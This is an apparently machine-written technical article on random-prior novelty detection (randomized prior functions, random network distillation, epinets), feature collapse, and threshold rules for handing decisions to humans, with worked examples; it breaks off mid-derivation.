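# Feature Collapse, Distance Awareness and Nuisance Novelty in Random-Prior Uncertainty

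## How a fixed random network signals an unfamiliar input

A neural network returns an answer for any input of the right shape, even one quite unlike its training data, and that answer often looks no different from its others. Random-prior methods are one way to detect such unfamiliar inputs. Each pairs a trained network with a random prior, a second network whose random weights stay fixed during training. The trained network learns to match or offset the random one on the training data, but it may fail to do so on other inputs. The size of the resulting mismatch gives a novelty score, which is higher for less familiar inputs.

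Researchers developed these methods mainly for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and benefits from visiting new situations. A system can also use the same score to tell when it should stop and hand the decision to a human. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way for robots that learn from human demonstrations, where an early warning gives a person time to step in.

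### Uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from lack of data

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. The network assigns each answer a probability of 0.5. This could be because the drawing is ambiguous and people split evenly over it, or because the network has had too few examples and more training would push it firmly to one answer. The prediction for one person is the same in both cases, but the joint prediction for two people looking at the same drawing differs. If the drawing is ambiguous, the first person's answer doesn't help predict the second's, but if the network only lacks data, the first answer is enough to predict the second.

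The ambiguity is aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice), and the lack of data is epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge). A common formula for the epistemic part, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) sets out in order to criticise its loose use, is

$$\text{epistemic} = H[p(y)] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p(y\mid\theta)]\big],$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the models that the data still leave plausible and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. With the ambiguous drawing, every plausible model predicts fifty-fifty, both terms equal one bit, and the epistemic part is zero. With too little data, half of the plausible models are certain of "rabbit" and half of "duck". The average prediction still has an entropy of one bit, each single model has none, and the whole bit is epistemic.

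*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only makes sense inside a chosen model. A coin toss counts as pure chance, for example, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point for engineering, where a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. Researchers also disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a learner has narrowed the field to two models that contradict each other, each with certainty. According to *Position* (2025), the learner's epistemic uncertainty is high if measured by how much the models disagree, as in random-prior methods, but almost zero if measured by how many models are left.

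The distinction still matters for an alarm that summons a person. The person may know the answer for an input on which the machine has no data, but cannot predict a fair coin flip any better than the machine can.

### Encoders and features

Most deep networks work roughly in two stages. An encoder turns the raw input, such as the pixels of a camera image, into a shorter list of numbers called features, and the remaining layers compute the answer from those features alone. Because the encoder is trained too, the features tend to keep information that helped with the training task and may lose the rest. A random prior can take either the raw input or the features as input. In the formulas for the first two methods below, $x$ stands for whichever one the designer uses.

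### The randomized prior function

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Member $k$ of the ensemble makes the prediction

$$q_k(x) = f_k(x) + \beta\, p_k(x).$$

Here $f_k$ is an ordinary trainable network, $p_k$ is that member's own random prior, and $\beta$ is a number that the designer picks to set how strongly the prior counts. The procedure for each member is short:

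1. Draw starting weights for $f_k$, and draw a separate random network $p_k$ and freeze it.
2. Make a slightly altered copy of the training data, by adding noise to the labels or by resampling the examples.
3. Train $f_k$, and only $f_k$, so that the sum $f_k(x_i) + \beta p_k(x_i)$ comes close to the label $y_i$ at each training input $x_i$.

The novelty score of an input is the spread of the predictions $q_1(x), \dots, q_K(x)$, for instance their standard deviation. At a training input, the loss pushes $f_k(x_i)$ towards $y_i - \beta p_k(x_i)$, which cancels the prior whatever its value, so the members agree up to the noise added in step 2. Far from the data, no term of the loss trains $f_k$ to cancel $\beta p_k$. According to *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), how much of the prior remains there depends on how much the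 observations determine the prior away from the training inputs.

Random starting weights alone may not give an ordinary ensemble enough variety. Osband and colleagues trained small networks on eleven points between −1 and 1, ten with the label 0 and the last, at $x = 1$, with the label 5. Networks that differed only in their starting weights fitted the points exactly and showed almost no spread anywhere on the line. Resampling the data for each network gave a wide spread far to the right of $x = 1$ and almost none far to the left, because any resample of zeros is still all zeros. The frozen network adds variety that does not come from the data, so the predictions also spread out on the left.

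For linear models with Gaussian noise, the same paper proves that training this way, with noisy labels and a suitable penalty on large weights, yields exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over models given the data. The proof does not extend to deep networks, for which the linear result serves only as a sanity check. The scale $\beta$ needs tuning. In a task where a cart must swing up and balance a pole, small values made the agent settle too early on doing nothing, while with large values the prior's influence took longer to fade.

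### A worked example

Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, with labels 1, 3 and 2, and the distant input is 5. The ensemble has three members, A, B and C, each with a random prior, and $\beta = 1$. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example has no label noise, and the trained part interpolates linearly between the training inputs and stays constant beyond the last one. Real networks interpolate less regularly.

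| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 3 | 2 | none |
| A: random prior | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A: trained part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A: prediction | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B: random prior | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: trained part | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B: prediction | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C: random prior | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| C: trained part | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C: prediction | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
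| Standard deviation of predictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At $x = 2$, member A's prior is 0, so its trained part supplies 2. Member C's prior is 2, so its trained part supplies 0, and both members predict 2. At $x = 5$, each trained part still has the value it learned at $x = 2$, but the priors have changed, so the predictions are 5, 2 and −1. Their mean is 2, the deviations are 3, 0 and −3, and the sample variance is $(9 + 0 + 9)/2 = 9$.

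In general, the prediction at 5 is $y(2) + \beta\,[p_k(5) - p_k(2)]$. The label sets the centre of the predictions but does not affect their spread, which measures how differently the priors change between the nearest training input and the new one. Doubling $\beta$ gives predictions of 8, 2 and −4 and a standard deviation of 6, so a raw score means little unless it is compared with the scores of familiar inputs under the same settings.

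Suppose further that the priors are straight lines between the columns of the table. At $x = 3$ the predictions are 3, 2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1, so the score grows with distance. But at $x = 1.5$, where there are no data either, all three members predict 2.5 and the score is zero, because the trained part is also straight between the two training points and compensates exactly for each prior. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found a similar effect on a synthetic regression task. Random priors made from ReLU networks, the common kind, which compute piecewise linear functions, lost their spread between clusters of training points. Priors built from cosines with random frequencies kept a spread that grew with distance from the data. A prior that hardly varies on the scale of the gaps in the data is therefore nearly useless inside them.

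### Random network distillation

An ensemble multiplies the cost of training. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed as a way to reward game-playing agents for reaching new places, needs only two networks. The target $g$ is random and frozen and returns a list of $m$ numbers. The predictor $\hat g$ is trainable, and training on the familiar inputs makes it copy the target's outputs. The novelty score of an input is the error that remains:

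$$s(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat g_j(x) - g_j(x)\big)^2.$$

The three random priors in the table can also be treated as the three outputs of one target. A predictor that uses straight segments, as before, matches them exactly at the training inputs 0, 1 and 2 and stays flat after that. At $x = 5$ it therefore returns 0, 1 and 2, while the target returns 3, 1 and −1. The errors are −3, 0 and 3, so the score is $(9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6$, compared with zero at the training inputs. The middle output contributes nothing because its target value is the same at 2 and 5. If the target has many outputs, they are less likely to all stay unchanged.

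Burda and colleagues explain RND's likeness to an ensemble through randomized prior functions. If every label is zero, the trained part of such a function has to learn the negative of the prior, which amounts to distilling a random network. On that reading, the RND score estimates the variance of an ensemble trained to predict zero for every input. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) later proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. Because RND doesn't use the real task's labels, its score measures how familiar an input is, not whether the task is hard there.

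Burda and colleagues list four causes of high prediction error: few similar training examples, randomness in the thing to be predicted, a predictor that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and an optimiser that fails to find a good fit. Only the first indicates an unfamiliar input. Randomness can trap an agent that seeks out errors in predicting the next image, because it will keep watching a television that shows static. RND avoids the problem of randomness because its target always gives the same output for the same input, and it avoids the capacity problem if the predictor can represent the target. The optimiser can still fail to find a good fit, so a trained predictor's errors seldom reach exactly zero, even on familiar inputs.

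As a check, the same authors trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number from one other class, with the total held constant. The error on unseen images of the other class fell steadily as its share of the training data grew. They took this as evidence against the worry that a good enough optimiser would learn to copy the target everywhere and leave no signal. The evidence covers one small data set, and the worry remains because *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows RND giving low scores in a region with no training data.

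RND inputs also need to be scaled properly because the frozen network cannot adapt to their range. Badly scaled inputs can make its outputs almost constant, so the predictor can match them even on unfamiliar inputs. The original method subtracts the mean from each input dimension, divides by the standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5.

### The epinet

Neither method so far makes use of a large model that someone has already trained. The epinet of Osband and colleagues does. It is a small network that reads features $\phi(x)$ from the larger model, often those of the last hidden layer, together with a random index $z$, a short list of numbers drawn afresh from a Gaussian distribution. The combined prediction is

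$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^P(\phi(x), z),$$

where $\mu$ is the large model's own output, $\sigma^L$ is the learnable part of the epinet and $\sigma^P$ is its random prior. One value of $z$ plays the role of one ensemble member. For a given input, the large model runs once, the epinet runs for many values of $z$, and the spread of the results is the novelty score.

The learnable part starts close to zero, so before training the variation with $z$ comes almost entirely from the prior. Each training step draws values of $z$ and applies the ordinary loss to the sum. The sum has to fit the training labels for every likely $z$, so the learnable part must offset the prior on the training data. Training does not require it to do so on features unlike those of the training data. The epinet's gradients do not flow back into the large model's features, so a designer can add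 an epinet to a finished model without disturbing it.

For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an epinet was added to a trained, frozen image classifier. The epinet had an index of 30 numbers and a learnable part with one hidden layer of 50 units. On joint prediction of several labels, which generalizes the rabbit-or-duck test, the combined model beat an ensemble of 100 full classifiers while using fewer parameters than two of them. This is strong evidence that the epinet separates ambiguity from lack of data on photographs like those it trained on, but weaker evidence that it can flag unfamiliar kinds of input.

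### Calling the human

All of these methods end in a single number, and the rule that turns the number into an action is the same for each. Deference means handing the decision to a human whenever

$$s(x) > \tau,$$

with a threshold $\tau$ that someone fixes in advance. In the robot system of Römer and colleagues, the score comes from RND and $s(x)$ is a sum over the last few time steps, so that one odd camera frame does not stop the arm. The threshold comes from a small set of runs in which the robot succeeded.

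The rule can fail in two ways. In a missed novelty, the system cannot handle the input, but the score stays below $\tau$ and no human is called. In a false alarm, the score exceeds $\tau$ and a human is called for an input the system would have handled. Both errors are defined by whether the system can handle the input, but the score measures how unfamiliar the input is. For example, a robot that has learned to grasp cups may also be able to grasp a cup of a new colour, so a high score that correctly reflects the new colour would still cause a false alarm. Römer and colleagues found pure novelty detection insufficient for this reason, so they let the robot's alarm sound only when the uncertainty in its planned actions is also high.

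The consequences of errors depend on the setting. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual ones. Misses may let a hazardous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or train operators to disregard alerts. This last effect is easy to underestimate, because operators who habitually disregard alerts will also disregard some that matter, and a short trial that counts each type of error will not show these later misses.

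Raising $\tau$ reduces false alarms but adds misses. Chow's rule, which *Removable Defects* (2026) applies to escalation, is the classical way to set $\tau$. The threshold depends on the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss, and the system must escalate more readily as the stakes rise. But the rule only sets a threshold on existing scores. If an input that the system cannot handle has the same score as an ordinary training input, no value of $\tau$ separates them.

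Suppose the three members in the table read features instead of the raw input, and the encoder gives 5 the same features as 2. Every prior and every trained part then returns what it returns at 2, so all three members predict 2 and the score is zero. This is feature collapse, and adding ensemble members or changing $\beta$ would not help. A random network that reads the raw input avoids this problem, but it can respond to a change of lighting or camera that doesn't matter for the task, which is nuisance novelty. Burda and colleagues gave their random network the game screen, Römer and colleagues gave theirs the robot policy's own features, and the ImageNet epinet has random networks on both the features and the image. Before choosing a threshold, the designer has to decide in which space an input should count as unfamiliar.

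## Where to attach the random network: raw inputs, learned features or both

The choice of what the random network reads comes first because it fixes which differences between inputs can affect the novelty score at all. Let $h$ be the encoder, and let $r$ stand for whatever RND, an ensemble or an epinet computes from the features to get its score. If the method reads features and nothing else, the score has the form

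$$s(x) = r(h(x)).$$

Two inputs with equal features therefore get equal scores, whatever $r$ is. An epinet samples new random indices on each run, so the two scores can differ slightly between runs, but they are identical when the indices are the same.

The system's answer also depends only on the features, so it gives both inputs the same answer, and whether that does harm depends on the task. If a robot should grasp red and blue cups alike, giving them the same features does no harm, and a low score on the blue cup is correct. But if a classifier's encoder gives a photograph of a mushroom the features of an umbrella, the classifier will answer "umbrella" with its usual confidence, and the score will be just as low. No choice of $r$ can distinguish these two cases, because $r$ receives only the features.

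### When the features are close but not equal

Exact equality is rare in a network with continuous outputs, so the practical case is a novel input whose features lie very near those of a familiar one. A function $r$ is $K$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the distance between its inputs. For a score on features this gives

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le K\,\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert.$$

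Suppose $K = 5$, the features of the two inputs are 0.01 apart, the familiar input scores 0.10, and the threshold is 0.40. The scores can differ by at most $5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$, so the novel input scores at most 0.15 and does not trigger the alarm. To reach the threshold, its features would have to be at least $(0.40 - 0.10)/5 = 0.06$ from the familiar ones, six times the actual distance. The actual difference in scores will usually be smaller than the bound, because $K$ is the steepest slope of $r$ anywhere and in any direction.

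Lowering the threshold to 0.14 might catch this input. But someone presumably chose 0.40 because ordinary inputs sometimes score 0.30 or 0.35, and the lower threshold would send all of those to a human. A steeper $r$ has a similar drawback. With $K = 30$ the bound would allow the novel input to reach 0.40, but fresh familiar inputs also lie some distance from their nearest training examples, and their scores could climb just as fast. A steeper $r$ only helps if the novel input's features are farther from the training features than a fresh familiar input's are. The cosine priors of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, which kept their spread between clusters of training points, also need such a gap.

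### Why more members, a larger prior or longer training cannot repair it

With a shared frozen encoder, these remedies all act on $r$ and leave $h$ as it was.

Adding ensemble members makes the estimate of the spread less noisy but does not raise the limit on how fast the spread can change with the features. If each of $N$ members is $L$-Lipschitz in the features, their standard deviation is Lipschitz with a constant of at most $L\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$, which is about $1.41L$ for two members and $1.005L$ for a hundred.

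A larger prior scale $\beta$ increases all the scores together. In the noise-free example of the previous section, doubling $\beta$ doubles every standard deviation. The familiar input then scores 0.20, the novel one at most 0.30, and a threshold set from familiar scores moves to 0.80. When Osband and colleagues varied $\beta$ for their ImageNet epinet, performance fell quickly once the prior became too large.

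Longer training reduces the remaining error on the training features. If the familiar score falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and the slope stays the same, the novel input scores at most 0.07. The predictor has learned to match the random network at a point 0.01 away, so it nearly matches the random network at the novel input too.

Many systems nevertheless share one encoder, because adding a small network to an existing model takes little extra computation. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the practice for reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answer. Several small networks, or heads, take the same embedding from a pretrained language model as input, and the standard deviation of their predicted rewards is the uncertainty. A penalty keeps each head near its random starting weights so that the heads stay different. But two answers with the same embedding get the same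 uncertainty, however many heads there are. The epinet in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) likewise uses only the final hidden layer of BERT, a language model.

The design in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for agents that learn from a fixed log of past behaviour, is a partial exception. Its epinet takes features of the situation, typically from the last hidden layer, and the agent's action as a separate input. An unusual action can therefore raise the uncertainty even if the encoder has merged the situation with a familiar one.

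### Giving each member its own encoder

With separate encoders, member $k$ computes its prediction from its own features $h_k(x)$, so a novel input is certain to get a familiar input's score only if every encoder merges the two. For example, suppose members A, B and C all predict 2 on a training input. The encoders of A and B merge a novel input with it, but C's does not, so A and B predict 2 again while C predicts 5. The mean is 3, the sample variance is $(1 + 1 + 4)/2 = 3$, and the score is its square root, about 1.7. If C's encoder also merges the inputs, the score is zero.

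Separate encoders help to the extent that they discard different information. Encoders trained on the same labels tend to discard whatever the labels do not require, which is the usual explanation of feature collapse, so they may well discard the same information. Encoders that start from the same pretrained weights are even less likely to differ in what they discard.

Plain ensembles also need a lot of memory and computation, since they store and run a whole model for every member. Two recent methods reduce these demands. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) keeps one pretrained transformer frozen and gives each member its own small corrections to the attention layers, each the product of two thin matrices. Sixteen members need about 14 times fewer parameters than sixteen full models and about 9 times less memory when running, though every member still needs its own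 pass through the network. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, 2026) splits each weight matrix into fixed directions, and each member learns only how strongly to weight them. This adds less than 1% to the parameters and performs comparably to a full ensemble. Neither method uses a random prior, so their members differ only because of randomness in the starting values and in training. Turkoglu's members also share the same directions, so they may merge the same inputs.

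### A second path for the image: the ImageNet epinet

A designer can also leave the encoder alone and give the random network a path around it, as Osband and colleagues did for ImageNet. Their epinet receives both the image and the last-layer features of a frozen ResNet, a standard type of image classifier, but its parts do not all read the same things:

- The trainable part is a variant of a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain fully connected network) that reads the last-layer features and the random index.
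- One half of the random prior is a frozen network of the same design with its own random weights. It also reads the features and the index.
- The other half is a set of 30 small convolutional networks, one for each number in the random index, which read the image directly. The epinet multiplies each network's output by its index number and adds up the results.

The convolutional networks break the form $s(x) = r(h(x))$, so two images with equal features can get different scores. It is less clear what these scores measure, because the trainable part does not take the image as input and cannot fully cancel a prior that does. If the loss is squared error and several training images share the same features, the best the trainable part can do is subtract each convolutional network's average output over those images. The remaining spread depends on how far each network's output for an image lies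 from that network's average.

Suppose one random convolutional network returns 1, 2 and 3 on three training images with identical features. The trainable part, which reads only the features, subtracts 2 from each. This leaves −1, 0 and 1, so two of the three familiar images keep some uncertainty however long training lasts. A novel image with the same features stands out if the network returns 6, which leaves 4, but not if it returns 2, which leaves 0. With 30 networks, a novel image is much less likely to be missed this way, but the leftover spread on familiar images remains. Real training images seldom have identical features, and ImageNet training uses a different loss, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. In their smaller synthetic tests, Osband and colleagues avoided the mismatch by letting the trainable part read both the raw input and the features.

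The epinet adds a modest amount of computation. It trained for 9 passes over the data, compared with 90 for the ResNet. At run time, a thousand draws of the index took less than half the computation of the whole network. The convolutional networks run only once per image because the index enters after them.

### The 2022 test on unfamiliar images

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested this same epinet, without retraining, on three collections of difficult images. They compared it with its base ResNet, in four sizes, and with ensembles of up to 30 independently trained ResNets.

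ImageNet-A contains images from known classes chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them. The epinet was about as accurate as its base network, with accuracy below 10%, but its joint predictions were far better. ImageNet-C contains ordinary test images with 16 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. The epinet made about as many errors as the base network, and every model's confidence fell steadily as the corruption became more severe.

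ImageNet-O comes closest to testing whether a model's uncertainty can serve as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, because its images belong to none of the 1,000 classes the models were trained on. The task was to rank these images as more anomalous than ordinary test images. The epinet beat the ResNet, and both beat the ensemble, but even the epinet was not much better than random ranking. The ResNets and ensembles were on average more confident on the ImageNet-O images than on the ordinary ones. Larger networks did somewhat better.

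This may be feature collapse, but Lu and colleagues did not measure distances between features, so their test cannot establish that. An encoder may have given a foreign image the features of a known class, or it may have given the image distinct features on which the classifier was still confident. Lu and colleagues suggest that a few features may dominate the prediction when an image belongs to no known class, and leave the idea for later work.

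The score was also the negative of the highest class probability after averaging over 1,000 draws of the index, whereas a random-prior alarm would use the spread across draws. A confident average limits how much the draws can disagree. If a class has an average probability of 0.99, the standard deviation across draws can be at most $\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01}$, or about 0.10. At an average of 0.5 it can be anything up to 0.5, so the highest class probability does not distinguish draws that all give about 0.5 from draws that disagree sharply. The result therefore counts against the epinet's spread on any images the epinet classified with near certainty, but leaves open whether the spread is useful on the others.

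Adding a small random network on raw pixels does not guarantee a useful ranking, since the epinet already had convolutional networks that read the image. Separate encoders do not guarantee one either. Each ResNet in the ensembles had its own encoder, yet the ensembles ranked the foreign images worse than a single larger network did. Lu and colleagues concluded that epinets need a stronger prior, for example by altering copies of the training images or making similar changes in feature space. Changes in feature space would not help with inputs that a frozen encoder has already merged.

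### Newer results on transformer and pretrained features

Mühlematter and colleagues compared an epinet with several ensembles on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model than the ResNet. Unlike the ImageNet version, their epinet takes only the 768 last-layer features as input, not the image, and the encoder kept training, although the epinet's gradients did not reach it. The models learned the 100 object classes of CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from either CIFAR-10, which has other everyday objects, or SVHN, which has photographed house numbers. The figures below are AUROC, the percent chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one, where 50 is guessing.

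| Method | CIFAR-10 as novel | SVHN as novel |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| Epinet on last-layer features | 77.4 | 78.6 |
| 16 separately fine-tuned networks | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Single network with low-rank corrections | 80.0 | 85.9 |
| 16 members, each with its own corrections | 82.1 | 89.9 |

The epinet improved on the single network by about two points in both cases, which is a real gain for a small addition but far from what an unattended alarm would need. The novelty score again came from the highest class probability, so the spread over the index was not tested here either.

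In these ensembles, how the encoder was trained mattered more than how many encoders there were. Sixteen fully fine-tuned networks did worse than one network on SVHN. Mühlematter and colleagues found, on a set of skin-lesion images, that fully fine-tuned members stay close to their shared pretrained weights, while members with low-rank corrections move in nearly unrelated directions. Even so, most of the improvement on SVHN came before any ensembling. The corrections alone added 9.5 points to a single network, and going from one such network to sixteen added another 4.0.

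The same paper also tested sixteen classification heads on one fully frozen encoder, without random priors. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.4%, compared with 76.6% for the single fine-tuned network. Consistent with the argument above, the paper says the design's main limit is that all the heads receive identical features, so they cannot represent uncertainty about which features matter.

A strong pretrained encoder can make feature-only scores much more effective. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) tested classifiers on frozen features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image model. None used a random prior, but their scores also had the form $r(h(x))$. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the novel one, the proposed method had a false-positive rate of 0.8% at a 95% true-positive rate, against 2.6% and 3.2% for two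 alternatives on the same features. The encoder must therefore have kept most house numbers apart from the familiar objects, and the differences between methods came from $r$. This is an easy pair, though, so the result does not show that the encoder preserves every difference a given task depends on.

Pretrained features can also replace the random target. Jeong and colleagues note that the pretraining then determines which inputs are treated as similar, with no setting to adjust how small a difference counts as novel. They consider this useful when the pretrained encoder ignores the same things the designer wants to ignore.

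Römer and colleagues made the most direct comparison for an alarm, running RND on both raw camera images and the robot policy's own features. The features worked significantly better, which they attribute to fewer false alarms and a smaller need for data. The point about data is plausible given the sizes involved. In one of their tasks, an image has $3 \times 512 \times 512 = 786{,}432$ numbers and the policy's features have 64, while the familiar data came from 50 successful runs. In the two tasks on physical robots, there were only ten runs. Ten runs show a predictor little of the ordinary variation in hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so much of that variation will probably register as new.

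Attaching the random network to learned features does not by itself prevent false alarms. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) tested standard novelty scores, not random priors, with five CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes. The scores separated batches containing new classes from clean familiar batches with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, but they were little or no better than chance (0.50 to 0.57) at separating the new classes from familiar images with altered colour and lighting. Any nuisance changes that the encoder retains will also reach a random network attached to its features.

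### Choosing between the options

| What the random networks read | Cost | Familiar data needed | Missed novelty | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | An extra network that processes the whole input | Most | None caused by the encoder, but the predictor may still copy the target too well | Most likely, since lighting and camera changes all count |
| Last-layer features | A small network on features the system already computes | Least | Any novel input that the encoder merges with familiar ones | Fewer, if the encoder discards the nuisance |
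| Features and image, as in the ImageNet epinet | Small extra networks on the image and the features | Large in the published case, which used the ImageNet training set | Merged inputs can still differ in score, but with no guarantee | Some spread remains on familiar images |
| Features from a separate encoder per member | Up to one full model per member | Enough to train or adapt every encoder | Inputs that all the encoders merge | Depends on what each encoder retains |

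The random network need not attach to the last layer, because an epinet may read the activations of any layer of the larger model. In a plain feedforward encoder, each layer is computed from the one before, so inputs with equal activations at an early layer stay equal at every later one, while inputs that differ early may merge later. Moving the random network to an earlier layer can therefore shrink but never enlarge the set of exactly merged inputs, but it also means more features to learn and more nuisance variation in them.

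A designer who wants both paths can also keep them separate, with one score on the features, another on the raw input, and a threshold for each. If the system flags an input when either score passes its threshold, it misses a novel input only when both scores are low. If each score alone flags 2% of familiar inputs, the pair flags between 2% and 4%, depending on how often the two false alarms coincide. Separate scores also help the person reviewing a flagged input. A high raw score with a low feature score means that the input looks different but the system is processing it as something familiar. This may be a harmless change of lighting or a novel input that the features don't distinguish from familiar ones, and the reviewer can check which.

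## Why encoders merge novel inputs with familiar ones, and how to find out

Feature collapse happens when an encoder maps inputs unlike the training data onto the features of training inputs. The term comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which presents a classifier that learns a centre for each class in feature space and measures uncertainty as the distance from an image's features to the nearest centre. Training moves the features of each training image towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres, but the loss does not depend on where the features of other images land. An image unlike the training data can therefore land near a centre and get low uncertainty. The same can happen with a random prior that takes only the features as input.

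### What the labels do not need

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both with a standard Gaussian distribution, and the label is the sign of $x_1$, with occasional random flips. The best classifier uses only $x_1$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues ask what should happen when such a classifier receives the input (1, 1000). If the numbers are medical measurements, 1000 is alarming and someone should look at it. If $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so training on the labels alone cannot determine which differences the encoder should keep.

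The classifier can ignore $x_2$ without increasing its loss, but keeping $x_2$ has little effect on the loss either. Whether $x_2$ remains in the features depends on the starting weights, the architecture and the regularization. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks any weight that does not help reduce the loss. Collapse is therefore a matter of degree, and it is hard to predict from the training recipe.

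Discarding information can also improve accuracy. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), a classifier may do better on its training distribution by exploiting spurious correlations, and the resulting features may not reflect a change in the inputs. Suppose every training photograph of a boat includes water. An encoder that detects water can then discard the boat's shape, and it may map a car in a flooded street close to the boats.

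Making an encoder smooth does not prevent merging, since a function that returns the same output for every input is perfectly smooth. Some merging is also unavoidable. A colour image of $32 \times 32$ pixels has 3,072 numbers, and a continuous encoder that turns it into 640 features must give some different images identical features. This is a problem if the system would mishandle any of those images.

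### An encoder that keeps one coordinate of two

Suppose the training set has four inputs. The inputs (1, 1) and (2, −1) have the label "plus", and (−1, −1) and (−2, 1) have the label "minus". The encoder keeps only the first coordinate:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1.$$

The training features are 1, 2, −1 and −2, and their signs give all four labels. The novel input $U = (1, 10)$ is at a distance of 9 from the nearest training input, (1, 1), but both have the feature 1, so the feature distance is zero. The novel input $V = (10, -1)$ is at a distance of 8 from the nearest training input, (2, −1), and the feature distance is also 8.

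The encoder gives the novel input $U$ the same feature as (1, 1), so an RND score computed from $h$ is the same for both. It maps $V$, which is also novel, to a feature far outside the training range, where the predictor was not trained, so the score for $V$ can be high.

Trained networks can also merge novel inputs with familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trained a network to separate two clouds of points in a plane and then fed it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, placing a marked point that was far from both clouds on top of one of them.

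### When the training objective rewards merging

The 2021 paper presents DUE, a model that puts a Gaussian process on top of an encoder. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With common kernels the correlation fades with distance, so predictions become uncertain far from the data. Deep kernel learning computes the kernel on learned features instead of raw inputs, and trains the encoder and the kernel together.

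This training maximizes the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training labels before fitting them. For $N$ labels $y$ with Gaussian noise, it is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12 \log\lvert \sigma_f^2 K + \sigma_n^2 I\rvert - \tfrac12\, y^\top(\sigma_f^2 K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y + \text{constant}.$$

$K$ contains the correlations between the features of the training inputs, $\sigma_f^2$ is the signal variance, which scales the whole kernel, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The first term is a penalty on complexity and the second measures how well the model fits the data. The argument of van Amersfoort and colleagues that this objective causes feature collapse has four steps:

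1. Write the noise variance as a multiple $s$ of the signal variance, so that the matrix becomes $\sigma_f^2 A$ with $A = K + sI$. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, proved that at the best value of $\sigma_f^2$ the data-fit term equals $-N/2$, whatever the kernel.
2. Only the complexity penalty can then still change. It equals $\tfrac{N}{2}\log\sigma_f^2 + \tfrac12\log\lvert A\rvert$. With $\sigma_f^2$ already at its best value, the penalty can fall only through $\log\lvert A\rvert$.
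3. If the encoder gives two training inputs the same features, two rows of $K$ are identical and the determinant of $K$ is zero. As $s$ also goes to zero, $\log\lvert A\rvert$ goes to minus infinity and the marginal likelihood grows without limit.
4. An ordinary Gaussian process cannot exploit this by moving its inputs, because they are fixed. An encoder can move their features almost anywhere, so only its limited capacity stops the process.

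Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute step 2. The best signal variance is itself a function of the kernel, $\sigma_f^2 = y^\top A^{-1} y / N$. When they put this back into the penalty, it becomes

$$\tfrac{N}{2}\log\!\big(\tfrac1N\, y^\top A^{-1} y\big) + \tfrac12\log\lvert A\rvert,$$

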